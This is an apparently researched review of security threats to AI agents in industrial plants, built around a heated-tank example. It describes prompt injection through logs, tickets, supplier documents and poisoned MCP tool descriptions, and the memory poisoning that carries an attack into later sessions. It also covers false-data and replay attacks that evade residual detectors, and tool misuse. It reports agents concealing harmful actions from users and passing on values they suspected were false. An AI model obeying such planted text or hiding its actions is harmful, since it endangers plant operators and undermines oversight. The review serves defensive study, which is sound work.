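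*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how network agents respond when such records are hostile. The agents received a legitimate task together with a ticket, alert, log, chat message or extract from a runbook (a written procedure for operators). Half of the 80 attack scenarios contained crude orders to ignore policy. The rest imitated ordinary business, with false claims that a manager had approved a change or that a vendor required it immediately. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of 240 trials. The three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is more relevant to a plant that runs a modest model on its own hardware than to one that uses a leading model in the cloud.

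### Logs and paperwork

Outsiders can often write part of a log, even though it looks like an internal record. For example, a system may record a user name exactly as someone typed it on the login page. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) used this weakness against agents that diagnose faults in cloud services. Shah ran 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls five times each on eight models. Many of the planted commands looked like the recommended fix for an error, with a reference to an invented procedure. Software intercepted the agents' commands before they could do any damage.

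When the agents had permission to investigate and fix problems, the results varied enormously:

| Model | Trials in which it issued the planted command |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed none of the planted commands, but in 19.4 per cent of trials it issued a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the hostile text apparently still affected its behaviour. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44 per cent of runs with harmless logs, so it would be a poor choice for a plant even if nobody attacked it.

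Plausible instructions worked better than forceful ones. GPT-4o resisted an obvious "system override" in all five attempts but obeyed a disguised instruction that cited a made-up procedure number in all five. Explicitly telling the models not to carry out any fixes cut the rate at which most of them issued the planted command to zero or nearly zero, but Llama still issued it in 30 per cent of trials.

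Commercial filters missed almost all of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each flagged one, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters that did recognised the same attacks when the surrounding log entries were removed, so timestamps and error codes were enough to disguise an instruction. Shah's agents worked on Amazon's cloud, not in a factory, but plant logs also contain many timestamps and error codes.

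An attacker can exploit an agent even if it has no tools. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini review security logs in which the record of an intrusion also contained instructions to the model. False claims of authority led it to label 68 per cent of the malicious entries benign. When the model was asked to write a summary, text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict succeeded 96 per cent of the time, often by making the model omit or play down the attack. If a plant's security team relied on such summaries, an intruder could add text to each suspicious request to help conceal it. The study covers only one small, fairly old model, and even that model never changed a label in response to the plainest orders to ignore earlier instructions.

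Attackers can also place instructions in documents from suppliers. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn data sheets, maintenance notes, supplier offers and other industrial documents into structured records. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1 per cent of the injections worked. That figure combines two injection methods, and the rate was 57.0 per cent when the instruction was inside the source document. Injections worked in 84 to 90 per cent of trials with three small open-weight models, 55.8 per cent with GPT-4o and 10.7 per cent with a Claude model, which the paper calls both Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

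The most effective instructions told the model that a fact was wrong and supplied a replacement. They succeeded in 97 per cent of trials on maintenance work orders, in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45 per cent with Claude, which resisted nearly everything else. Watson and colleagues suggest that such instructions resemble ordinary requests, since people often correct documents. In the tank example, the maintenance note "the thermometer reads nine degrees high" is a false correction of this kind, and the agent cannot tell from the wording alone whether it is true. Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against several sources, which here could mean a second thermometer.

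### Memory that outlasts the attack

Hostile text can influence every later step of a session, even after the agent has finished with the document that contained it, because the text stays in the context until the host application removes it. *AgentSys* (2026) treats this persistence as a central feature of indirect injection and proposes isolating outside material from the agent's main memory.

An agent with long-term memory can carry the problem into the next session, as the tank's agent did with its note about the thermometer. Such a note may also lose its source. "A contractor wrote that the thermometer reads high" can become "the thermometer reads high", which looks like the agent's own finding. A filter that treats tickets as untrusted may not check the agent's own notes.

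Poisoned memory can also spread. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a review of MCP security, describes hostile material that passes between sessions and between agents through shared files. If a second agent schedules maintenance from the tank agent's notes, it may book a technician to recalibrate a thermometer that was already accurate.

When an attacker uses an agent's memory, the harmful batch may come weeks after the contractor has left and the ticket is closed. The session log from the day of the batch would contain no hostile document. Engineers could trace the cause more easily if every note in memory included its source and date. They could also set notes about instruments to expire unless a person confirms them.

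### Tools poisoned before the session starts

Tool descriptions can also carry hostile instructions. Under MCP, the host application puts these descriptions in the model's context before the user asks for anything. A tool's poisoned description can therefore influence the agent's plans even if the agent never calls that tool.

MCP keeps servers separate, but putting their tool descriptions in the same context weakens that separation. A weather service has no direct access to the SCADA server, for example, but its tool description could include an instruction to raise the tank's setpoint on cold days. The agent would then raise it with the SCADA tool, without the weather service sending anything to the plant's controllers.

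In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on eight models from 2024 and 2025 by hiding hostile instructions in the descriptions of 32 tools. They gave the agents harmless requests, then inspected the test computers for evidence of damage. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 72.3 per cent for Qwen3 32B to 99.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The agents usually also completed the user's request, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

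Attacks succeeded in 95.2 per cent of trials when they changed the description of a tool the agent already had, and in 82.8 per cent when they added a new one. A plant that vets each new tool but lets existing ones update themselves would therefore guard only against the less effective attack. Gaire and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for a malicious update in which a developer publishes an honest tool, waits for people to install it and then alters it. They also describe servers that imitate the names of trusted ones.

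In some of Liu and colleagues' trials, the agent later detected the harm and undid it, for example by restoring a deleted file. Mistakes in physical processes are harder to undo. An agent that detected its mistake at the tank within five minutes could still save the batch, but after 15 minutes the product would have spoiled.

A compromised server can also attack during the session, through its replies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, set up malicious servers whose tools returned false error messages, messages posing as the user's, or false notices that another tool had replaced them. They tested 12 kinds of attack, including combinations, and the highest success rate was 75.83 per cent. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because they were better at following instructions and using tools. The leading models of 2026 fit this pattern less well,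 as some of the most capable are also among the most resistant to injection.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) may itself add some risk. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that the same attacks succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points more often when they ran through MCP.

Attackers have already tried supply-chain attacks outside industry. In an incident Shah recounts, someone planted a prompt in a code-editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, instructing it to delete cloud storage and shut down servers. Plants face the same risk whenever an engineer installs an MCP server from a public website, which is how veganmosfet obtained the WinCC server. No one has reported that server to be malicious, but an engineer who installs one has to trust its developers and every later update. Using a fixed version and comparing tool descriptions with an approved copy would at least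 reveal a change.

### How far the defences have come

Some of the best evidence on leading models comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also concealed it in its final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker with less information should do worse on a single attempt.

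The competition has continued with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates on the related benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give results from earlier tests, which are not directly comparable.

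| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |

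Training has helped. Opus 5 cut the rate within 15 attempts by almost two thirds compared with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark. But progress is uneven across developers. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, which failed 20.8 per cent of the time.

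Repeated attempts matter a great deal in a plant. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, one attempt in 500 succeeds on average, and someone who can write to a log may be able to make 500 attempts in an afternoon. The risk grows somewhat more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 4.7 per cent chance per attempt, at least one of 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 63 per cent. Presumably some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly, and a plant would not know in advance which kind it had.

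How often injection attempts succeed also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but failed often when it operated a graphical interface. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, with safeguards running, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. None of these tests included a control room, so plant owners should not assume that a low failure rate carries over to maintenance tickets and alarm lists.

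Filters can add protection but often make the agent less useful. Safeguards reduced Opus 4.6's failure rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, which is still far too high for an agent that controls a heater. Against Liu and colleagues' poisoned tools, a filter lowered GPT-4o's failure rate from 99.7 to 84.4 per cent but did not lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In Ying and colleagues' tests, another filter cut the success rate of the most effective indirect attack from 45.1 to 3.6 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 85 to 40 per cent.

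Marking outside text as untrusted has given mixed results. One such technique, spotlighting, cut the same attack's success rate to 0.3 per cent in Ying and colleagues' tests, but ordinary task completion fell to 62.5 per cent. With the small models in Shayoni and colleagues' network tests, 18.3 per cent of attacks still got through.

Ying and colleagues separate the agent from its checker. The checker receives the system prompt, the user's request, a cleaned-up history and the proposed tool call, but not the outside text, and assesses whether the tool, the purpose and the details all fit. The attack success rate fell to 0.65 per cent on average, with little loss of usefulness. They did not test attacks optimised by algorithm, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence have broken defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

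An attack on the tank can also be harder to detect than the attacks in most of these tests. In a typical test, the user asks for a summary and the attacker wants the agent to send money, so a checker can detect that the action isn't part of the task. But the tank's agent is supposed to change setpoints. A checker can reject 79 °C if the operator asked for 70 °C, but 79 °C may look reasonable if the operator asked only for the batch to be ready on time.

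Shayoni and colleagues' most successful defence prevents any text the agent reads from authorising a major change. Before such a change, ordinary software checks the device, the exact change and the permitted time against a separate approval record. A claim in a ticket that a manager has approved the change has no effect unless it matches the record. None of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and all the genuinely approved changes went through. The result depends on the attacker being unable to alter the record.

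At the tank, the record could hold the approved temperature for each batch. The agent could still decide when to heat, but no delivery order or maintenance note could make it heat the product to 79 °C. The record would not protect the batch if the thermometer were wrong.

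## False measurements and the agent's picture of the process

An attacker who makes the tank's thermometer read nine degrees low can spoil the batch without changing the setpoint. The PLC heats the product until the reading reaches 70 °C, but the product is then actually at 79 °C. The setpoint still matches the approved recipe, so every check on the agent's commands passes. Engineers call this false data injection, which means replacing true measurements with false ones to mislead whoever acts on them. Hidden instructions work only on something that reads text, but a false measurement also misleads the PLC and the operators.

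In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine measurements and sends them again later. A recording made while a tank was steady at 70 °C could hide that the tank is now overheating. It would look more natural than an invented value because it contains a real thermometer's small fluctuations.

### Where false numbers enter

Which systems receive a false measurement depends on where the attacker changes it. If the thermometer is wrong, the PLC, the operator display and the agent all receive the wrong temperature. If the attacker alters only the copy that reaches the agent through its MCP server, the PLC still receives the right one. An agent's data usually passes through more software than a PLC's, which gives an attacker more places to change it.

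Some attacks don't require a break-in. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) describes a device, small enough to fit inside a coffee cup, that uses electromagnetic interference to shift the output of voltage and current sensors. The false reading is the true value plus a bias.

*Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes an experiment on a microgrid (a small local power network) run by several software agents. Saad and colleagues fed the agents false frequency measurements, and the agents disconnected customers unnecessarily. The attack did not require access to the AI model.

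### Checking the thermometer against the heater

A model-based detector predicts each measurement from what the equipment is doing. It then subtracts the prediction *ŷ* from the actual measurement *y* to get the residual:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

The detector weights the residual according to the sensor's normal error, so a one-degree gap counts for more with a precise thermometer than with a crude one. It raises an alarm when the size of the weighted residual passes a threshold.

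Suppose the agent's setpoint is 71 °C and an attacker freezes the reading at 70 °C. A simple on-off controller keeps the heater at full power because the reading never reaches the setpoint. If we ignore heat losses, the tank warms by about 0.71 °C a minute, so after *t* minutes the detector predicts 70 + 0.71*t* and the residual is −0.71*t*. If the thermometer is normally accurate to about 0.5 °C, an engineer might set the threshold at 2 °C.

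| Time | True temperature | Reading | Residual | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 70 °C | 70 °C | 0 | The attack begins |
| About 3 minutes | 72 °C | 70 °C | −2 | The residual detector raises an alarm |
| About 11 minutes | 78 °C | 70 °C | −8 | The product begins to spoil |
| 21 minutes | 85 °C | 70 °C | −15 | The ordinary alarm stays silent if it uses the same thermometer |
| 35 minutes | 95 °C | 70 °C | −25 | The safety trip acts, using its own sensor |

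The detector leaves eight minutes to save the batch. Without it, nothing might intervene until the trip.

An agent that read only the temperature would probably not notice in time. A reading of 70 °C is one degree short of the target, so heating would appear nearly complete. After several minutes the agent might detect that the last degree was taking too long, but it could just as well attribute the delay to a weak heater. With the thermometer that reads nine degrees low, the reading would be exactly the 70 °C the agent had requested.

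An agent that also read the heater's power would have the evidence to detect a false measurement, but it would still have to think of comparing the two. The comparison takes one line of arithmetic, so it makes more sense for ordinary software to check every reading.

A perfectly flat temperature reading is suspicious in itself because real thermometers fluctuate. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) uses near-zero variation over a long period as one sign of a frozen sensor in water-treatment data. Replayed readings would pass that check but would still conflict with the heater's power data, unless the attacker replayed that data too.

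### Why a consistent lie passes

Larger plants have many sensors, and a detector can check them against one another. The standard model is

*y* = *Hx* + *e*

where *y* is the list of measurements, *x* is the true state of the plant, *H* describes how each measurement depends on that state, and *e* is noise. The detector finds the state estimate *x̂* that best fits the measurements, by weighted least squares. This amounts to multiplying *y* by a matrix *K*, for which *KH* is the identity matrix, provided that the sensors are sufficient to determine the state. The residual is *r* = *y* − *Hx̂*.

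Now suppose the attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, where *c* is any change of state the attacker wants to fake. The new estimate is

*K*(*y* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

(*y* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *y* − *Hx̂* = *r*

The attack leaves the residual unchanged because the false measurements are as consistent with one another as the true ones were, but they correspond to a different plant state.

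For example, suppose the product in the tank is at 79 °C and two thermometers read 79.1 and 78.9. If the attacker lowers only the first reading by nine degrees, the detector receives 70.1 and 78.9, estimates 74.5 °C and finds residuals of −4.4 and +4.4. With a normal error of half a degree for each thermometer, the sum of the squared weighted residuals is about 155. This is far above 6.6, the threshold that would give false alarms 1 per cent of the time, so the detector catches the attack. If the attacker lowers both readings by nine degrees, the estimate becomes 70 °C, the residuals are +0.1 and −0.1, and the sum is 0.08, the same as without an attack.

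Bahi and Masrur (2026) note in *GridAnchor* that attackers can build false data that passes the two usual residual tests in power grids, one based on the sum above and the other on the largest single weighted residual. The attacker has to know *H* reasonably well and alter every measurement that the faked change would affect. This is hard in a refinery with thousands of sensors and much easier at a tank with one thermometer.

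Bahi and Masrur built a detector for a related problem, in which AI agents running a simulated power grid pass wrong numbers to one another. It checks the agents' claims against measurements and a model of the grid. It mostly missed messages that were outdated but internally consistent, which is also how a good replay attack would look.

An attacker can also avoid detection by falsifying the measurement gradually. If the thermometer's error grows to nine degrees over ten hours, the heater has to supply only about 1 kW more than the detector expects. A tank with slightly worse insulation than the engineers assumed would produce the same discrepancy. A stricter threshold would catch the attack but also cause false alarms whenever the heat-loss estimate was a little off.

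One response is to disturb the process on purpose. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) presents a method that uses small probing actions to work out which sensor is false, then stops using that sensor. On an inverted pendulum, a simple balancing system, it worked much better than methods that only filter out odd readings or rely on predictions, especially in long attacks. At the tank, this would mean switching the heater off briefly. A replayed recording would not show the resulting drop in temperature, but a thermometer with a constant error would still respond normally.

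### The University West simulation

*Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (Shrestha, Banda and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents under this kind of attack in a simulated smart factory with temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity sensors. The team, led from University West in Sweden, built the agent system twice, once with the toolkit CrewAI and once with LangFlow. The CrewAI version had five agents with separate jobs, such as monitoring sensors and responding to problems. The LangFlow version put the readings into a prompt, sent it to the model and displayed the model's decision. The researchers later moved this version to Python because LangFlow's interface was too limited.

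Both versions used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The prompt told the model it was a safety monitor and asked it to summarise the conditions, judge whether the system was operating normally and act automatically.

The researchers simulated four attacks: false data injection, replay, a flood of traffic to overwhelm the system, and adversarial inputs, which contain small changes designed to make a model misjudge them. They also built a separate detector from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces imitations and the other learns to tell them from real data. They trained the second network on normal sensor data to flag anything unusual. Unlike a residual detector, it did not use an equation for how the equipment should behave.

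The test had three phases. Without attacks, the detector correctly classified everything as normal. With attacks but no detector, neither version of the agent system detected anything. With both, the results were as follows:

| Measure | CrewAI | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all cases classified correctly) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were real attacks) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
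| Recall (share of attacks caught) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| False positive rate (share of normal cases flagged) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC (how well the detector ranks attacks above normal cases; 1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The paper's conclusion says that the detector caught most attacks, but the recall figures show that it caught half at most. The high AUC means that the detector usually scored attacks higher than normal readings, so a lower alarm threshold would probably have caught more of them.

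Shrestha and colleagues do not state how many cases they tested, but the LangFlow figures are consistent with a test of ten cases. If the detector caught three of seven attacks and correctly passed all three normal readings, its recall would be 0.43 and its accuracy 0.60. No smaller test gives these figures, though a larger one with similar proportions would. The CrewAI figures could come from as few as three cases.

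Results from ten cases would be very uncertain. Three catches out of seven are compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 10 to 82 per cent. The perfect precision would be weak evidence too, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal readings would still pass all three normal readings one time in eight. By contrast, the test data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research, contain 449,919 samples, about 12 per cent of them taken during attacks, according to *SRLR* (2025).

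The comparison between the toolkits is also flawed because they did not face the same mix of cases. With no false alarms, CrewAI's accuracy and recall imply one normal case for every two attacks, while LangFlow's imply about three for every seven, a difference too large to come from rounding. If the LangFlow test had seven attacks, detecting one more would have raised its recall to 0.57, above CrewAI's. The text also gives LangFlow's detection rate as 0.47, although the table has 0.43 and the paper defines detection rate by the same formula as recall.

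GPT-4o mini's complete failure without a detector may reflect the information it received more than its abilities. The researchers gave it sensor readings in the prompt and asked whether conditions were normal. A replayed normal reading is abnormal only in its age, so no model could recognise it from the numbers alone. The researchers did not break the results down by type of attack, so it is unclear whether the model also missed attacks it could have caught.

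The simulation therefore supports only the conclusion that an agent can accept false readings when it has nothing to compare them with. It does not provide a reliable detection rate or a reason to prefer CrewAI. It also does not show how a current model would perform if it could check heater power, past batches and a second thermometer.

### What newer models do with wrong numbers

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from office and computing tasks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) sabotaged the tools of agents running on six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, typically a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent, they did so in only 58.8 per cent. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials without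 sabotage, so some of the detections in sabotaged trials were probably luck.

If the same holds in a plant, an attacker would do better to falsify a thermometer's reading than to disable the thermometer. The false value could also be subtler than Kraishan's, since nine degrees is only about 13 per cent of 70 °C.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents altered results from web searches, document summaries and calculations. When the calculations returned plausible false values, 14 models passed them on in 35.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 4.9 per cent for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. The larger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated false search results about half the time. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but still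 gave the user the wrong one.

A model could find it harder to detect a false thermometer reading than a wrong calculator result, because it can redo the calculation but has no independent information about how hot a tank is.

Telling agents to check their results has had mixed success. Instructions to verify made Yang and colleagues' agents less likely to adopt false values, but in Kraishan's tests, an extra line asking the agent to check each result had no effect on detection. The check also has to use independent evidence, since a falsified thermometer can give the same wrong reading twice. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found that a second attempt was a good defence against a single false result, but that agents still adopted wrong answers when the later checks were also false.

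When detection is their main task, language models can do better than University West's detection rate of zero. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a model performed about as well as strong conventional detectors that had the same inputs and were trained on labelled examples.

### False sensor data in a maintenance agent

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) provides more direct evidence on industrial agents. Its agent ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and scheduled maintenance for simulated jet engines. A separate neural network used sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles each engine had left. The agent then chose immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action.

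The researchers added a fixed pattern of small errors to the sensor readings, which shifted the estimates by 65 cycles on average and made healthy engines look close to failure. Even when the prompt set out the decision rule, the agent made a harmful decision in 54 per cent of the cases where one was possible. A security monitor that tracked where data came from and restricted the agent's tools made no difference, because the agent was using a permitted tool with data from an approved source.

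Arunkumar and colleagues' own monitor relies on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life cannot go up and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor compares each estimate with the engine's recent history and refers implausible ones to a person. A second check compares the agent's decision with the one the estimate should lead to. Together, the two checks reduced harmful decisions to 12 per cent. When there was no attack, they referred 8 per cent of cases to a person.

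The decision check alone increased harmful decisions to 88 per cent. Without it, the agent had sometimes ordered an inspection, which happened to be safer, when the false estimate called for immediate maintenance. The check made the agent follow the false estimate more closely. The validator that Vyas and colleagues propose could have the same weakness, since it evaluates actions partly by the state of the plant, which it must also determine from sensors.

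An idealised attacker who knew the monitor's limits could still trigger needless maintenance in 64 per cent of readings from healthy engines by shifting the estimates in small steps. Each false estimate the monitor accepted became part of the history it used to check the next one. The tank's detector would have a similar weakness if it regularly reset its prediction to match the thermometer.

### A controller, an agent and an operator

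None of these experiments gave the same false data to a fixed controller, an agent and a human operator, so any comparison has to be based on how each works. The thermometer that reads nine degrees low is a useful example for comparing them.

The PLC would heat the product to 79 °C every time. It cannot detect the false reading unless an engineer has programmed a comparison, but its mistake is predictable, so the engineer can calculate the effect in advance and add a fixed check. More advanced controllers that plan with a model of the process are also vulnerable, because they keep a plant within its limits only while that model remains valid (*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, 2026).

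An agent could do better than the PLC, because it can look up the heater's power, compare the batch with earlier ones and ask for another measurement, but it may not do so consistently from one run to the next. It can also spread the error further than a PLC would, for example by rescheduling deliveries or saving a false note about the heater in its memory.

Engineers can give an agent some of the knowledge it needs. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent for equipment that supplies very dry air to industrial rooms. The plant's operating rules favour dew-point sensors over relative-humidity sensors, which are unreliable below about 5 per cent humidity. Fixed software also limits how far and how often the agent can change a setpoint. Such limits would slow an agent that reacted to a false reading, but they would not save the tank's batch, because the setpoint there never changes.

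An operator who looks only at the display would also see 70 °C, and Stuxnet fooled operators in the same way. But Vyas and colleagues note that operators also interpret alarms, procedures, plant diagrams, interlocks and trends when something goes wrong. They can also walk to the tank and check it with a hand-held thermometer, but a steady reading of 70 °C gives them no reason to do so.

The safety trip already has its own temperature sensor, which would read 79 °C. A one-way copy of that reading would let ordinary software compare the readings from the two thermometers and warn both the agent and the operator if they disagree, without giving the agent access to the trip.

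## Misuse of the agent's tools

In tool misuse, the agent itself sends the harmful request, often after hostile text has misled it. This differs from false readings, which can spoil a batch even when the agent sends no improper command. The agent may have a tool it should not have, use a permitted tool with a harmful value, or make several permitted calls that are harmful only in combination.

### A tool the agent does not need

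Suppose the tank's MCP server offers a tool for changing alarm limits because the vendor included one, but the agent does not need it to plan the heating. If someone misleads the agent into raising the alarm limit from 85 to 120 °C, the alarm will no longer warn operators before the safety trip. Removing the tool prevents this even if the agent is misled.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Few organisations follow it closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases. Giving an agent unnecessary tools is therefore a risk even if nobody attacks the agent.

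*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries two ways to improve the agent's choice of tool. The first is a prompt that tells the agent to prefer the weakest sufficient tool and to retry at the same privilege level before using a stronger one. The second is training the agent to use the stronger tool only as a last resort. Retrying would be useful in a plant, where a brief network fault can make a request fail. But both approaches leave the choice to the model, so removing the stronger tool wherever the job allows is safer.

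A plant can also limit how the agent uses the tools it keeps. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply least privilege at five levels:

| Level | What the plant limits | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent has | It can write the setpoint but not the alarm limits |
| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | It cannot write while preparing a report |
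| Argument | The values in the call | It can set at most 77 °C |
| Data | How much a tool returns | It receives today's orders without payment details |
| Delegation | What it passes on to a helper agent | A maintenance agent can read temperatures but not write setpoints |

### A permitted tool with a harmful value

The tank's agent needs the tool that writes setpoints, so the plant has to check the value in each call. Popular software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All four let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values.

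In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain let through a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. The request was well formed, so a format check could not have caught it. The tank's server does check that a setpoint is in range, but it uses the same range for every batch, regardless of what temperature the product can tolerate.

Mellafe Zuvic built a checker, ScopeGate, that compares each tool call with a list of approved values outside the model's control. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls by an AI attacker that could learn from earlier refusals. An early version rejected amounts above a ceiling but let through the special software value "not a number", because the test of whether that value exceeds the ceiling is always false. A range check on setpoints should therefore accept only values it can confirm are in range.

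In a related test of 27 models, cheaper models intended for heavy use attempted unauthorised tool calls in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for leading models. A plant that chooses a cheaper model therefore depends more on the check on its tool calls.

### Harmless calls that add up to harm

*STAC* (2025) describes attacks in which each tool call passes a safety check but the series does harm. According to *AGATE* (2026), the order of the calls, their values and their authorisation determine whether the combination is harmful. Suppose the tank's agent can correct a batch's recipe and set any temperature the recipe allows. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent that changes the recipe to 79 °C and then raises the setpoint to 79 °C passes both checks.

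One defence is to learn which sequences of tool calls are normal. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) recorded 60 ordinary runs of each of two office applications and used them to derive the permitted inputs for each tool and the permitted order of calls. The software then caught 18 of 20 violations but also rejected 8 of 80 legitimate runs. Some of the rejected runs were unusually long or slow, and others took a path that the recordings did not include. This is a serious weakness in a plant, because recordings of ordinary operation are unlikely to include recovery from a fault.

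A learned order of calls would also not stop an agent from raising the tank's setpoint by two degrees several times if the recordings contained repeated small increases. The plant would need to limit the total increase. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that uses an agent's original task to limit what it accumulates over a series of calls. They were concerned with information, such as a secret that an agent can infer from several harmless records. Physical quantities are easier to limit because software can add up the changes to a setpoint. But that total does not account for changes the agent also makes to the recipe.

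### The confused deputy and its log

If a contractor's maintenance note leads the agent to raise a setpoint, the agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In the standard example, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user without access to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

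*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem for a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*), meaning the right *r* over the object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*), so the deputy has it;
3. *U* sends *D* a request; and
4. *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence.

In the tank example, *U* is the contractor, *D* is the agent, *o* is the setpoint and *r* is the right to write it. The definition does not require bad intent, so it could also cover a contractor who misread a thermometer. The third condition fits less well, because the contractor may never have meant the note as a request to the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat this as typical of agents, which receive the request as content inside a document or a tool's reply.

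The resulting log entry looks the same as one for a legitimate change. It shows the agent's own identity, a valid credential, a permitted tool, a value within range and a successful write. Surapani and colleagues call this an attribution gap, meaning that the log identifies the program that made the call but not the person whose task justified it. They consider a misused call with a valid identity more dangerous than one without, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

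Vyas and colleagues suggest a log that would record, for each action the model proposes, the information it retrieved, the validator's verdict and the outcome. An investigator at the tank would then find the maintenance note among the agent's inputs. But if the agent had read 20 other documents before the write, the log alone might not show which document caused it.

Surapani and colleagues also suggest that once an agent has read untrusted material, it should lose permission to write until someone authorises it again. This would suit an agent that seldom needs outside documents, but the tank's agent reads delivery orders every day, so an operator would have to approve nearly every change.

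### When a valid write changes nothing

Even after a PLC accepts a harmful write, the plant may be unaffected. If someone forces a tank's heater output on while the tank is at its setpoint, the PLC's logic can switch the heater off a fraction of a second later. An interlock can also block the command.

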